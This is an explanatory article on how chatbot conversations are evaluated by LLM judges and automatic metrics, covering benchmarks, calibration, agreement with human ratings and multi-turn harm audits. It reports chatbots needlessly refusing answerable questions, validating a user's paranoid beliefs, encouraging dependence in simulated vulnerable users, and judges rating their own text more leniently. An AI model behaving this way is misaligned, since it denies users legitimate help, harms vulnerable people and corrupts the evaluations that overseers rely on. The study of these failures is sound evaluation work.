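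The researchers chose the anchor set by trying 1,000 random subsets and keeping the one that gave the smallest Wasserstein distance between the judges' scores and people's scores. This distance is the average amount by which scores would have to move for one distribution to match the other. With 32 conversations chosen this way, the formula reduced the distance from 0.69 to 0.48. A line fitted to minimise the distance directly reduced it to 0.41, but the formula is simpler and needs no fitting.

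The calibration also carried over to the phone calls, where the average distance between the judges' distributions of overall success scores fell from 1.44 to 0.29. But people only compared the calls in pairs and didn't score them, so this result shows that the judges now use the same scale as each other, not that the scale matches what people think of the calls. The judges still pick the wrong call as often as before.

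### One planted flaw

Stronger models did much better on a different kind of test. Tang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RankJudge*, built pairs of conversations that differ in a single flaw, so that the right answer is fixed in advance. The flaw is one of seven:

- a later reply contradicts an earlier correct one
- the assistant evades the question
- a disorganised reply buries the answer
- the assistant invents an answer that its source doesn't contain
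- the assistant forgets an instruction the user gave earlier
- the assistant guesses what an ambiguous question means instead of asking
- the assistant refuses a question that it could answer

The almond cake is close to the fifth kind. The conversations concern machine learning papers, biomedical research and companies' annual reports. The researchers built each pair as follows:

1. GPT-5.5 outlines two conversations about the same document and decides which exchange in one of them will contain the flaw.
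2. It writes the two conversations separately. The better one contains the same temptation. If the flaw is an invented answer, for example, the user in the better conversation also asks something the document doesn't cover, and the assistant admits that it doesn't know.
3. GPT-5.5 checks that the outline makes sense, that only the intended reply has the flaw, and that the document supports every other claim.
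4. The researchers drop pairs on which all judges gave the same verdict, pairs that people had found ambiguous or mislabelled, and the hardest 5% of the rest.

The flawed reply must match the others in tone and length, so a judge can't find it by length. Of 1,200 pairs, 652 remained. People checked 120 pairs and found 17 ambiguous or mislabelled. Most of these were among the hardest pairs, so the researchers dropped the hardest, though keeping them would barely have changed the ranking.

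A judge gets credit on a pair of conversations only if it identifies the better one, the exchange with the flaw and the kind of flaw. With five exchanges, a random guess would be right one time in 70. Tang and colleagues rated 21 judges and all the pairs on one scale, treating each judge as a chess player and each pair as an opponent. The probability that a judge solves a pair is 1 / (1 + 10^((pair's rating − judge's rating) / 400)).

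The last two columns of the table apply this formula to two typical pairs. The hard pair has a rating of 1,525, the median for ambiguous questions, and the easy pair has a rating of 849, the median for unnecessary refusals.

| Judge | Rank | Rating | Solves hard pair | Solves easy pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 1,959 | 92% | over 99% |
| GPT-5.5 | 2 | 1,867 | 88% | over 99% |
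| Gemma 4 31B | 6 | 1,695 | 73% | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 11 | 1,510 | 48% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 21 | 762 | 1% | 38% |

The best judges of spring 2026 could find most of the planted flaws and explain what was wrong, while the weakest rarely could. When weak judges made mistakes, they tended to label almost everything as evasion. For the weakest, the share of pairs with that label was about 42 percentage points too high. Openly available models such as Gemma 4 31B outranked several well-known commercial ones and cost less than a tenth as much per comparison as Gemini 3.1 Pro.

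GPT-5.5's second place needs correcting for self-preference, a judge's tendency to do better, or be kinder, on its own text. When the researchers had Opus 4.7 write a smaller set of 107 usable pairs, GPT-5.5 fell to seventh place and Opus 4.7 rose from eleventh to third. The other 19 judges kept almost the same order, and Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed first. Within each set, one model wrote both conversations in every pair, so a judge couldn't choose its own text over a rival's. A judge probably did better on its own text because it recognised the kinds of flaws it would write itself. A more obvious risk is that a model rates conversations in which it also played the chatbot. *Audio MultiChallenge* avoids this by not using the models under test as judges.

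In the one case that Tang and colleagues examined closely, the choice of model mattered more than the prompt. They were surprised that Opus 4.7 ranked below the smaller Sonnet 4.6, so they rewrote its prompt four times, adding hints about the kinds of flaw, an explicit comparison of the two conversations, decision rules and step-by-step reasoning. No version made it as accurate as Sonnet 4.6 or the older Opus 4.6, and they advise evaluators to change the judge model instead of refining the prompt.

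The evidence doesn't fully support that advice. Opus 4.7 sets its own amount of thinking and wrote 549 tokens per comparison, compared with 1,723 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. All the models ran on default settings, so a higher setting might have closed the gap. But more thinking doesn't guarantee a good verdict, since several judges in the middle of the ranking used 7,000 to 10,000 tokens per comparison.

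The judges also rated each conversation alone, from 1 to 10, in a sample of 100 pairs. The ranking of judges based on these ratings had a Spearman correlation of 0.81 with the ranking based on pairwise comparisons. Gemini 3.1 Pro rated the flawed conversations more than four points lower on average, but the difference was less than one point for the three weakest judges. A developer who needs a score for each conversation should therefore test the judge on that task.

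RankJudge's conversations are based on source documents, which makes some errors easier to find. Tang and colleagues note that a judge can check an invented answer directly against the document, and inventions were among the easiest flaws to catch. Open-ended chat has no such document. The planted flaw also determines which conversation is better, whereas in practice one conversation may be friendlier and the other more accurate. A judge must find flaws to weigh them, but even one that finds them may weigh them differently from the people who use the chatbot.

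### Do concrete criteria explain the difference?

Other recent studies report far higher agreement between LLM judges and people than the 0.32 on CANDOR. Four of them used defined qualities or written criteria, which suggests that LLM judges do well when given specific things to check.

*Audio MultiChallenge* has the most concrete criteria. People talked to a voice assistant until it made a mistake, then wrote yes-or-no criteria for the reply it should have given, for example that it should not mention leather products. Each conversation has its own criteria, 1,712 in total. When judging whether replies met these criteria, OpenAI's o4 Mini agreed with human graders with a kappa of 0.87, and the weakest of the six judges reached 0.77.

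*EVA-Bench* (Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon and colleagues, 2026) tests voice agents for airlines, healthcare personnel offices and computer support. Its LLM judges rate defined qualities, some of which concern the whole call. Conversation progression, for example, covers whether the agent repeats itself, remembers what the caller said and keeps moving towards a solution. Agreement between the judges and human linguists, measured by kappa, was between 0.78 and 0.85.

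In *Dialogue-SWEBench* (King and Flanigan, 2026), coding assistants have to find out from a simulated user what is wrong with a program. Gemma 4 31B rated the assistants' naturalness and coherence from 1 to 3, and people rated 360 of the same dialogues. The researchers measured agreement with a version of kappa that penalises a two-point difference four times as heavily as a one-point difference.

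*MultiTalk* (2026) replaces one participant in real recorded conversations with a voice model. The conversations are mostly meetings and average 33 minutes. Judges score the model's contributions on qualities such as relevance and keeping track of who said what. People scored 100 samples, 20 for each of five systems.

| Study | What the judge decides | Whose verdict it should match | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
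| *Audio MultiChallenge* | Whether the last reply meets a written criterion | People checking the same criterion | Kappa 0.87 |
| Bogavelli and colleagues | Defined qualities of a call | Linguists | Kappa 0.78–0.85 |
| King and Flanigan | Naturalness | People reading the dialogue | Kappa 0.70 |
| King and Flanigan | Coherence | People reading the dialogue | Kappa 0.51 |
| *MultiTalk* | Qualities of one participant's contributions | Human raters | Correlation 0.84–0.90 |
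| Züfle and colleagues | Success of a long chat | The participants | Correlation 0.32 |

Kappa and correlation measure different things, so the figures in the last column are only roughly comparable. The most concrete criteria are at the top and the vaguest question is at the bottom, but the details don't fit the explanation very well.

The two results from King and Flanigan are the closest to a controlled comparison, because they used the same judge, dialogues and scale. The instructions for coherence were more itemised. The judge checked whether each message follows from the ones before it, and whether the assistant's messages together lead towards a solution. A dialogue that meets both criteria earns a 3, and one that meets only one earns a 2. The levels for naturalness had loose descriptions, such as a dialogue with "some minor issues", but agreement was higher for naturalness than for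 coherence.

One reason may be that failures of naturalness were obvious. One assistant never replied to the user in about a quarter to a third of its dialogues, and another repeated parts of its hidden instructions. The coherence criteria were explicit, but the second one requires judging the whole dialogue, and people may not agree on it either. Both judges compared assistants more reliably than they rated single dialogues. Among pairs of assistants whose human ratings differed significantly, the naturalness judge ranked all 42 correctly and the coherence judge ranked 43 of 51 correctly.

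One of the CANDOR prompts was a small test of this explanation. It had the judges answer specific questions from the participants' survey before they gave a score. It was the best prompt for only one of the seven combinations of model and input, where the correlation was just 0.09. The phone calls are also evidence against the explanation. People largely agreed on whether an agent had completed a booking, which is a concrete question, but the judges did no better than the duration rule.

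Zhang and colleagues compared asking a model directly about overall quality with averaging its separate scores for coherence, engagingness, diversity and informativeness. For Chimera 13B, a weaker model, averaging raised the correlation with the labels on whole conversations from 0.56 to 0.68. It made almost no difference for ChatGPT (0.707 against 0.709) and slightly lowered the correlation for another open model. The gain was larger for models whose four scores differed more, since averaging nearly identical scores adds little.

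The range of quality among the conversations explains more. Qwen3.5-27B's correlation was 0.28 on CANDOR but 0.85 for the final score in *MultiTalk*, although conversations in both averaged over half an hour. The five systems in MultiTalk were all poor, with average scores from 2.5 to 13.2 out of 100 compared with 68.7 for the people they replaced, and some hardly spoke. A judge could probably get much of the ranking right by noticing which systems said anything sensible. The CANDOR conversations are between people and mostly pleasant, but even the small judges did well when the researchers picked out the best and the worst.

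The source of the human labels matters too. In Audio MultiChallenge, the graders and the judge answered the same yes-or-no question about the same text, whereas in CANDOR the participants reported how they had felt and the judge had to infer it. Bogavelli and colleagues also describe more work on their judges than the other teams do. They defined each quality, collected test examples, revised the prompts where the judge made mistakes, and then chose a model for each judge. Their high agreement may come from this work as much as from the criteria.

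Concrete criteria probably help, but none of these studies isolates their effect. To do so, researchers would need to have one judge rate the same conversations twice, once with an overall question and once with criteria, and compare both sets of scores with ratings from the same people.

Scoring by criteria can also favour longer replies. In Audio MultiChallenge, models that wrote longer replies met more criteria, and the relationship was nearly linear. The researchers read replies from the Gemini models, which scored highest, and concluded that these models understood the conversations better and weren't just padding their answers. Some criteria penalise unwanted content, but a list made up only of things to include would reward a reply that mentions everything.

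Evaluators then have to combine the criteria into one score. In Audio MultiChallenge, a chatbot that meets four criteria out of five fails the conversation. Bogavelli and colleagues likewise require an agent to reach a minimum on every quality instead of averaging. Under either rule, the almond cake would make the chatbot fail the dinner chat, provided one of the criteria covers it.

In Audio MultiChallenge's example of a memory test, a user mentions a nut allergy and later asks for a dessert recipe. A person reads the conversation, sees that the allergy matters and writes a criterion about nuts. The judge then reads only the last reply and checks it against the criterion, which takes hardly any understanding of the conversation. The kappa of 0.87 measures how well the judge does this check, after a person has done the harder work of deciding what to check. In a live conversation with a new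 chatbot, nobody knows in advance which remarks will matter. If the test specifies the user's goal, the evaluator can take criteria from it, much as PARADISE relies on a key of correct facts. Otherwise, the evaluator has to trust the judge to notice that the allergy matters.

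## How are the scores checked against human judgement, and what does agreement prove?

An evaluator who trusts a judge to notice the nut allergy needs evidence that its verdicts match people's. Researchers can test any metric in the same way, whether it counts laughs, predicts complaints or prompts a language model:

1. Collect ratings from people who judge the same quality that the metric should measure.
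2. Measure rater agreement on conversations that several people rated.
3. Choose the unit of comparison, which is either the single conversation or the system's average over many conversations.
4. Compute the correlation between the metric's scores and the ratings for that unit.
5. Compare the result with a trivial baseline, such as the length of the transcript, which did well on the long chats and phone calls that Züfle and colleagues studied.
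6. Repeat the test on conversations with systems that the metric's designers did not use.

Few studies do all six, and a missing step usually makes a metric look better than it is.

### Enough ratings to measure disagreement

A fixed budget of ratings can cover many conversations once or fewer conversations several times. With one rater per conversation, nobody can tell how much of a rating is personal taste. *Operationalising Multi-Dimensional Evaluation for Conversational Agents* (2026) compares an automatic evaluator with 12,980 records that four trained people labelled. Each record has only one label, so the paper can't report rater agreement.

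*ConvoDrift* (2026), a collection of conversations whose tone changes along the way, reduced the number of ratings needed by having all three raters score only some of the conversations. All three rated 175 conversations, two rated another 300, and one rated a further 375. These 1,500 ratings covered 850 conversations, compared with 500 if all three had rated every one. The 175 shared conversations are enough to estimate agreement, and Krippendorff's alpha for whether the tone had drifted was 0.76.

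Agreement between human raters is itself an estimate, and it can be very rough. *DialFork* (2026) measured it with AC1, a relative of Cohen's kappa. For one of its questions, the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.28 to 0.86, or from poor agreement to excellent. The researchers then compared 13 versions of LLM judges with the raters. They claim only that their chosen judge's agreement with people falls within the range of people's agreement with each other. Even a mediocre judge can fall within a range that wide.

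### Right about chatbots, useless on conversations

The choice of unit can change the result completely. In this invented example, people rate twelve conversations from 0 to 100, four with each of three chatbots, and a metric scores the same conversations.

| Chatbot | People's ratings | Average | Metric's scores | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10, 20, 30, 40 | 25 | 32, 34, 31, 33 | 32.5 |
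| B | 35, 45, 55, 65 | 50 | 52, 54, 51, 53 | 52.5 |
| C | 60, 70, 80, 90 | 75 | 72, 74, 71, 73 | 72.5 |

The metric ranks the three chatbots in the same order as people do, so its correlation across systems is 1. But its rankings of each chatbot's own conversations don't correlate with people's. People rank chatbot A's conversations 1, 2, 3, 4 from worst to best, and the metric ranks them 2, 4, 1, 3. The squared differences add up to 10, so the Spearman correlation is 1 − 6 × 10 / (4 × 15) = 0. The correlation is also 0 for B and C.

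Pooling all twelve conversations gives a correlation of 0.85, which hides the problem. A program that only recognised which chatbot had written the replies could produce scores like these. Such a program would help a buyer choose a chatbot, but it wouldn't help a developer find the conversation with the almond cake among a thousand of chatbot C's conversations.

Yeh and colleagues tested FlowScore, a trained metric that models how information flows through a conversation. On DSTC9, its Spearman correlation with people's ratings was 0.90 across the 20 systems but 0.14 across the 2,200 conversations. If a metric's errors are independent, averaging the roughly 110 scores for each system makes them about ten times smaller (√110 ≈ 10.5). A metric that tracks quality only weakly in individual conversations can therefore still rank systems well. Neither correlation was calculated within a single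 system.

Correlations between system averages are also easy to overinterpret when there are few systems. Two of the datasets in the same study had only two systems each, so every metric's correlation had to be 1 or −1, and BLEU's was 1 on both.

*Sell More, Play Less* (Su, Hu and colleagues, 2026) shows how to check whether hidden groups explain a correlation with human scores. The researchers had language models sell products to a simulated customer with one of five levels of resistance. Their automatic score combines an LLM judge's rating of the selling with a trained classifier's estimate of whether the customer will buy. Eight people scored 2,000 of the conversations, all kept apart from those used to develop the automatic score. Their scores had an alpha of 0.86, and the automatic score had an average Pearson correlation of 0.86 with them. Easy customers lead to higher scores, so this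 correlation might have come only from the difference between easy and difficult customers. The researchers therefore recalculated it within each resistance level and still found an average of 0.83.

### Twenty-three metrics on other people's data

The 2021 retest of 23 metrics on ten datasets by Yeh and colleagues remains the broadest comparison from before LLM judges. For single replies, they recommended USR, GRADE, DEB and USL-H. All four use models trained to tell suitable replies from unsuitable ones, and USR and USL-H add checks such as fluency. For whole conversations, they recommended FlowScore, PredictiveEngage (which estimates how engaging each reply is), DynaEval and FED. The table shows why they needed two lists. Its first column of results covers replies to a two-message context.

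| Metric | Single replies, short context | Conversations in the FED dataset | Conversations in DSTC9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRADE | 0.57 | −0.07 | −0.07 |
| DEB | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.13 |
| USR | 0.50 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| USL-H | 0.46 | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| DynaEval | 0.13 | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| FED metric | −0.07 | 0.32 | 0.12 |
| FlowScore | – | 0.00 | 0.14 |

The metrics that were best at judging single replies were almost no use for judging whole conversations. Results for whole conversations were also inconsistent. FlowScore did best on one set of conversations, but its scores had no relation to the human ratings on the other.

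The conversation data had longer contexts, averaging 87 words in FED and 232 in DSTC9, compared with 23 for the reply data in the first column. Many of the metrics used BERT, which reads only a limited amount of text, and most of those got worse as the context grew. The conversations were also live and the chatbots were stronger, so fewer replies were obvious nonsense.

Different groups of raters may understand even the same word differently. The metric HolisticEval had a correlation of 0.76 with coherence ratings on its designers' own dataset, but did poorly on coherence in FED. Yeh and colleagues suspect that the two groups of raters used different definitions of coherence, but they couldn't check because the first group's instructions were not public.

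LLM judges have since replaced most of these metrics, but they need retesting for the same reason. In *ChatChecker*, Mayr, Schimpf and Bohné (2025) prompted GPT-4o to rate whole conversations. Its Spearman correlation with people's overall ratings was 0.68 on FED. On three sets of 100 task-centred conversations, its correlation with people's ratings of user satisfaction was only 0.27, 0.25 and 0.22. Samples of 100 give rough estimates, but chance can't explain a gap this large. Anyone relying on the FED result alone would badly overestimate how well the judge works for a booking service.

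Old test data can also make the task too easy. Mendonça, Lavie and Trancoso (2024), in *On the Benchmarking of LLMs for Open-Domain Dialogue Evaluation*, point out that most of the standard datasets contain replies from weak chatbots, and that raters judged qualities such as fluency, on which current systems hardly differ. Three members of their laboratory read 100 dialogues written by GPT-3.5 and found no fluency problems. A metric can therefore correlate well with human ratings on the older data by spotting clumsy replies, which is of little use for evaluating current systems.

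### A contest that ignored minus signs

The twelfth Dialog System Technology Challenge (DSTC-12), held in 2025, tested metrics on 120 conversations their designers had not seen. The metrics scored ten qualities, including empathy, trust, relevance and overall quality, and could use only models with fewer than 13 billion parameters. The organisers ranked the entries by their mean Spearman correlation with human ratings across the ten qualities. Their own baseline, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and a single prompt, came first with a mean of 0.168.

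That mean ignores minus signs, so a correlation of −0.28 counts as much as one of 0.28. This avoids penalising a metric just because its scale is reversed, which is easy to fix. For example, a metric might measure how much a chatbot repeats itself when the raters scored how well it avoids repetition. But ignoring the sign also gives credit to a metric that mistakenly tends to score conversations higher when the raters scored them lower.

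*Neural Models and Language Model Prompting for the Multidimensional Evaluation* (Elizabeth, Kasicka and colleagues, 2025) reports the correlations for the team's four entries with their signs included. The team's classifier reached −0.28 for relevance, so it tended to give higher scores to conversations that people found less relevant. This beat the baseline's 0.23 under the contest's rule, which ignores the sign. A reversed scale is an unlikely explanation, because the team had tuned its systems for positive correlations. The table gives each system's mean correlation with and without the signs.

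| System | Mean without signs | Mean with signs |
|---|---|---|
| Organisers' baseline | 0.17 | 0.12 |
| Prompted language models | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| Regression models | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| Mix of prompting and regression | 0.14 | 0.06 |
| Classifiers | 0.14 | 0.01 |

When the signs are included, the regression models match the baseline and the classifiers fall to almost zero. Differences this small mean little, but in the first column all five systems look equally good.

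A metric that produced random numbers would have correlations scattered around zero, but the mean of their absolute values would be about 0.07 for 120 conversations. Many conversations in the contest's data have ratings for only some of the qualities, and with 60 conversations per quality the mean would be about 0.10. The contest results of 0.14 to 0.17 should therefore be compared with 0.07 to 0.10, not with zero.

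Elizabeth and colleagues had expected to do much better. On training data set aside for checking, their regression models averaged 0.42 and their mixed system 0.50. They blame overfitting and a change in the rating scales. The scale for relevance, non-repetition, proactivity and curiosity ran from 0 to 100 in the training data, though most ratings lay between 6 and 10, and from 1 to 10 in the test data.

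One explanation is that some of the raters, who included online workers and laboratory members, used a 10-point scale and others a 100-point one. If so, a model could have reached a high correlation by detecting which batch a conversation came from, just as the metric in the invented example detected the chatbot. The results fit this explanation, because on exactly these four qualities the correlations for the regression models and classifiers were between 0.65 and 0.79 on the held-out data but only between −0.28 and 0.20 on the test.

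Averaging over many conversations would not necessarily have made the metrics agree with human judgement. According to the organisers, the automatic scores ranked Mistral much higher than people did. Averaging cancels random errors but does not remove a consistent bias toward one chatbot's style.

### How much can noisy ratings explain?

Researchers usually blame a low correlation between a metric and human judgement on noisy ratings. Subasic and colleagues found that their metrics correlated more strongly with human ratings as they restricted the data to items on which more raters agreed. Noise would cause this, but so could differences in difficulty, because people agree more readily on clear cases, which are also easier for a metric to score.

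A standard formula estimates how much of the shortfall noise can explain. It treats each rating as a true value plus a random error. Reliability, written R, is the share of the variation in the ratings that comes from the true values. Random error multiplies the correlation by √R, so dividing by √R undoes the damage:

corrected correlation = observed correlation / √R

The best trained metrics had correlations of about 0.20 with human ratings on DSTC9, where rater agreement was between 0.56 and 0.59. If we treat an agreement of 0.57 as the reliability of the ratings, the corrected correlation is still low, at 0.20 / √0.57, or about 0.26.

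Even 0.26 may be too high, because researchers usually compare a metric with the average of several people's ratings, which is more reliable than one person's. If 0.57 is the agreement between single raters, and three people rated each conversation, then the reliability of the average is 3 × 0.57 / (1 + 2 × 0.57) = 0.80, and the corrected correlation is 0.22.

FineD-Eval's correlation was 0.62 on FED and 0.20 on DSTC9. By the same formula, noise alone could lower 0.62 to 0.20 only if the reliability of the DSTC9 ratings were (0.20 / 0.62)², or about 0.10. Raters that inconsistent would be close to guessing, so most of the fall must have other causes.

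The results for the 100 dialogues written by GPT-3.5 support the same conclusion. Mendonça and colleagues measured how closely each of their three raters matched the group's average, and got 0.65 for common sense, 0.70 for coherence and 0.74 for overall quality. The best of their eight combinations of judge model and prompt reached only 0.38 on overall quality and 0.27 on coherence. Correcting the 0.38 gives 0.41 to 0.49, depending on whether a rater's own score was part of the average. Most of the dialogues were coherent, which left few differences to detect, but the raters found some that the judges missed. The judges were models such as GPT-4 that are now far behind the best.

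Noise can't fully explain the results on the phone calls collected by Züfle and colleagues either, because people largely agreed about the calls and most of the judges still did no better than the duration rule.

The correction needs an estimate of reliability, which a dataset with only one rater per conversation, such as DSTC-12's, can't supply. It also removes only random error. If all the raters prefer long replies, the formula treats that preference as part of the true value, and a metric that measures length is rewarded for matching it.

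### Polite, efficient and unfinished

High agreement shows that a metric can reproduce people's answers to the question the researchers asked, but not that the question was the right one. A test of assistants that use online services demonstrates this.

*ToolTurns* (Gholami, King and Flanigan, 2026) tests nine agents on 2,620 problems, each of which begins with a vague request. In one, the user has heard about a big game and wants to know when it is. The agent has to find out that the user means a Los Angeles Lakers game in October before it can look up the date. A language model plays the user, answers the agent's questions, and then makes two more requests.

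An LLM judge then rates each conversation on five qualities (consistency, relevance, efficiency, correctness and adaptability), and the researchers combine the ratings into a weighted average from 0 to 1. The judge also decides, for each of the three requests, whether the user got what they needed. The table shows four of the nine agents.

| Agent | Quality score | Rank | Requests resolved | Rank |
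|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.817 | 1 | 56.3% | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.809 | 2 | 69.6% | 1 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.759 | 3 | 67.5% | 3 |
| GLM-5.2 | 0.685 | 7 | 67.9% | 2 |

Across all nine agents, the two rankings have a Spearman correlation of only 0.23. The judge agreed with people moderately well or better on both questions, with a kappa of 0.68 for whether a request was resolved and 0.53 for the quality ratings, but the two questions still led to different winners.

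GPT-5.4 mini did well on quality partly because it was efficient. It called online services 3.6 times per conversation, the fewest of any agent, and had the highest efficiency score, which counts for a fifth of the total. On one problem it scored 0.925 for quality even though it resolved none of the three requests.

The correlation of 0.23 is sensitive to individual agents because it comes from only nine. Without GPT-5.4 mini it rises to 0.64, so the two measures agree reasonably well for most of the agents. The gap between GPT-5.4 mini and Opus 4.8 is reliable, however, since each agent handled nearly 8,000 requests.

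The verdicts on whether a request was resolved also have a weakness. The judge can check the agent's answer only against information the agent looked up for that request, so it can fail an agent that correctly reuses something it found earlier. Gholami and colleagues don't know how often this happened. A developer who chose an agent by the quality score alone would have picked GPT-5.4 mini, which, unless these errors fell mostly on it, left about 13 more requests in every hundred unresolved than the runner-up.

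## Can a conversation-level score catch harm that builds up over many messages?

In an invented chat, a man tells a chatbot that his neighbour is sending him signals with the porch light. The chatbot answers that the light is probably on a timer. The man writes that the pattern changed the week he bought a car, and the chatbot answers that this must be unsettling. He asks how he could keep track, and it suggests noting dates and times. Then it helps him write a letter telling the neighbour to stop. Anyone who read only the advice about dates and times would see nothing wrong with it. The harm lies in how the chatbot went from doubting the signals to treating them as real, although the man never offered good evidence for them.

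To catch this, an evaluator has to follow the chatbot's position on a claim and check whether new evidence explains any change in it. Other harms depend on what the user has disclosed so far, since several small worries can add up to a serious one. Others depend on how often something mild recurs. Telling a user once that they have grand significance does little damage, but *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), a study of people who reported being harmed by chatbots, found that the chatbots did this in 37.5% of their messages.

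A recurring behaviour can look common or rare depending on whether one counts conversations or messages. Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Reliance to Overreliance*, studied 114 conversations donated by users of the companion apps Character.AI and Replika. Annotators looked for 14 behaviours that can signal emotional overreliance, such as letting the chatbot decide whether one's feelings are justified. At least one appeared in 63.2% of the conversations but in only 9.8% of the users' messages. Neither figure measures risk well. The most frequent behaviours were mild, such as talking about one's private life, and a long conversation is likely to contain at least one of them. Five conversations held 61% of the marked messages, and annotators could link harm to the chatbot in only 10.5% of the conversations.

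### Simulated users with a vulnerability

In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*, Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) tested nine chatbots in conversations with users played by Claude Sonnet 4.5. Three psychiatrists wrote 30 user profiles by combining five vulnerabilities (depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder and insecure attachment) with six things such a user might want, such as confirmation of a belief, permission for a risky step or an exclusive friendship. In one profile, a user with paranoid experiences trusts nobody except the chatbot. Sonnet had instructions to stay in character and steer the chatbot towards a failure, but not to ask outright for help with self-harm or violence.

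Each profile talked to each chatbot three times, for a total of 810 conversations. Each conversation lasted at most ten exchanges, and Sonnet could stop early if it judged that the chatbot had failed or the conversation was complete. LLM judges then scored the conversations from 1 to 10 on 13 dimensions. One covers concerning behaviour overall, and others cover specific risks such as reinforcing unhealthy beliefs, encouraging dependence and downplaying symptoms.

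For the clinical validation, 27 doctors rated 375 single exchanges without seeing the rest of the conversation. The judge's scores had a correlation of 0.49 with the doctors' ratings, compared with 0.41 between two doctors rating the same exchange, so the judge did about as well as another doctor. Because the doctors' ratings are noisy, even a perfect judge would reach a correlation of only about √0.41 = 0.64, which makes 0.49 closer to the maximum than it looks. But few of these doctors may have been mental health specialists, since none of the ten who stated a specialty named psychiatry.

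The check on whole conversations relied on one psychiatrist, Weilnhammer, who had helped write the profiles. Weilnhammer scored 270 of the conversations, and the agreement with the judge was 0.73 (intraclass correlation, another measure of rater agreement). This is the more relevant check for harm that builds up, but it would be more convincing with several independent clinicians.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest average for concerning behaviour, at 1.02, followed by GPT-5 at 3.02, and Grok 4 had the highest. Because Claude models had played the user and judged the conversations, the researchers repeated Sonnet's audit with GPT-5 in both roles, and its average rose to 1.9. That is still below GPT-5's 3.02, but different judges gave the two scores. Scores were highest for simulated users with psychosis or mania and lowest for those with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Newer versions generally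 did better than older ones from the same developer, except for Grok. All nine chatbots date from 2025 or earlier, so the ranking is weak evidence about current products.

### Two readings of the same conversation

The audit scored every conversation in two ways. Claude Opus 4.5 read the whole transcript and gave it one score on each dimension. Sonnet 4.5 scored each exchange separately, seeing only one user message and its reply. The average of Sonnet's scores for concerning behaviour correlated at 0.87 with Opus's score for the whole conversation.

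A developer could have sorted these 810 conversations from safest to worst fairly well with a judge that was shown at most two messages at a time. This is evidence against the view that detecting gradual harm requires scoring whole conversations.

The earlier messages still influenced the later replies. In a further experiment, the researchers replaced the first reply that scored 7 or more with a safer one and let the conversation continue. Over the next five exchanges, the chatbot's scores were about 0.4 points lower than in the unaltered version. A chatbot that has gone along with a belief for six messages may write a worse seventh reply, and a judge can often see the problem in that reply alone.

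The two readings probably agree more closely in this audit than they would in other settings. The 0.87 covers all nine chatbots together, so part of it may come from differences between them, as in the invented example with chatbots A, B and C. The simulated users were also told to pursue one theme throughout, so many exchanges contain evidence of the vulnerability, whereas real users often mention a problem once and then talk about something else. The two judges come from the same developer and used the same rubric, so they may miss the same problems. Sonnet 4.5 also scored its own replies in the exchange-by-exchange reading, and the researchers found elsewhere that models rate their own conversations about 0.9 points more leniently than other judges do.

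An average also ignores order. Suppose one conversation has scores of 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 for concerning behaviour, and another has 6, 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1. Both average 3.5, but the first chatbot is getting worse and the second is recovering. Weilnhammer and colleagues grouped conversations by how their scores changed over time and found four patterns: low risk throughout, gradual escalation, early escalation that persisted, and recovery. A single score for the whole conversation can't distinguish these patterns either, unless the rubric tells the judge to weigh how the conversation ends.

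### Five remarks, together or apart

Weilnhammer and colleagues acknowledge that their exchange scores can't show how earlier messages change the meaning of a later one. This limitation matters in the test that Peart, Hafner and Rocher (2026) describe in *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants*. They wrote a script of 21 user messages about everyday matters, such as what to cook with pasta and an egg. With three mental health support workers, they also wrote sets of five passing remarks that together suggest depression, psychosis or domestic abuse. In the depression set, the user mentions sleeping badly, having little appetite and withdrawing from other people.

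One version of the conversation has all five remarks in the last message, and the other has one in each of messages 1, 6, 11, 16 and 21. Two of the support workers set a minimum standard for the last reply, on a five-step scale from not acknowledging the distress to putting the user's safety before the task. With one exception, each of them set the same standard for both versions. The table shows how often six models met this standard across more than 7,400 conversations, which include a control version without the remarks.

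| Model | All five remarks in one message | Remarks spread over the conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 97% | 87% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 68% | 59% |
| GPT-5.5 | 59% | 3% |
| Grok 4.3 | 41% | 3% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 39% | 6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 26% | 4% |

The LLM judge in this study was given only the last user message and the reply to it. The evaluation still caught the failures because the support workers had considered all five remarks when they set the standard, and the judge only had to rate how strongly the reply responded. Without that standard, the exchange would have looked fine to a judge, since the user mentions a bad night and the chatbot offers some sympathy. Averaging the scores of such exchanges would probably give a good score to a conversation that the support workers consider a failure.

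The standard was also demanding. When the remarks were spread out, GPT-5.5 at least suggested getting support in 71% of conversations, but the support workers wanted more than a gentle suggestion in eight of the nine scenarios. Only the last reply counts, so a chatbot that urged the user to see a doctor at message 11 and didn't repeat the advice would fail. The researchers also ran the models without reasoning or a system prompt, so the results may differ from those of the products people use. The comparison between the two versions is more reliable than the percentages themselves, because the words surrounding the remarks were the same in both. The gap also remained when the researchers repeated the remarks word for word in the single message.

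### A judge that reads the history

In the audit, the judge that scored single exchanges had no conversation history. In *Breakdowns in Conversational AI*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave their judge, GPT-4o, the history when it scored single replies. They used a language model to extract a persona from each of 298 written dialogues about ethically difficult situations, such as theft. Each persona covers the user's background, emotional vocabulary, habits, attitude to the assistant, sense of responsibility and goal. Over six exchanges, the simulated user moves from hesitant to judgmental to angry, then challenges the assistant and finally withdraws.

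GPT-4o rated five chatbots from 1 to 10 on respectful tone, ethical guidance, empathy, and specificity and engagement. It rated every reply and then the whole conversation. Averaged over the four qualities, the two kinds of score differed by no more than 0.04 points for any chatbot. The best chatbot, also GPT-4o, scored 7.79 for replies and 7.82 for conversations.

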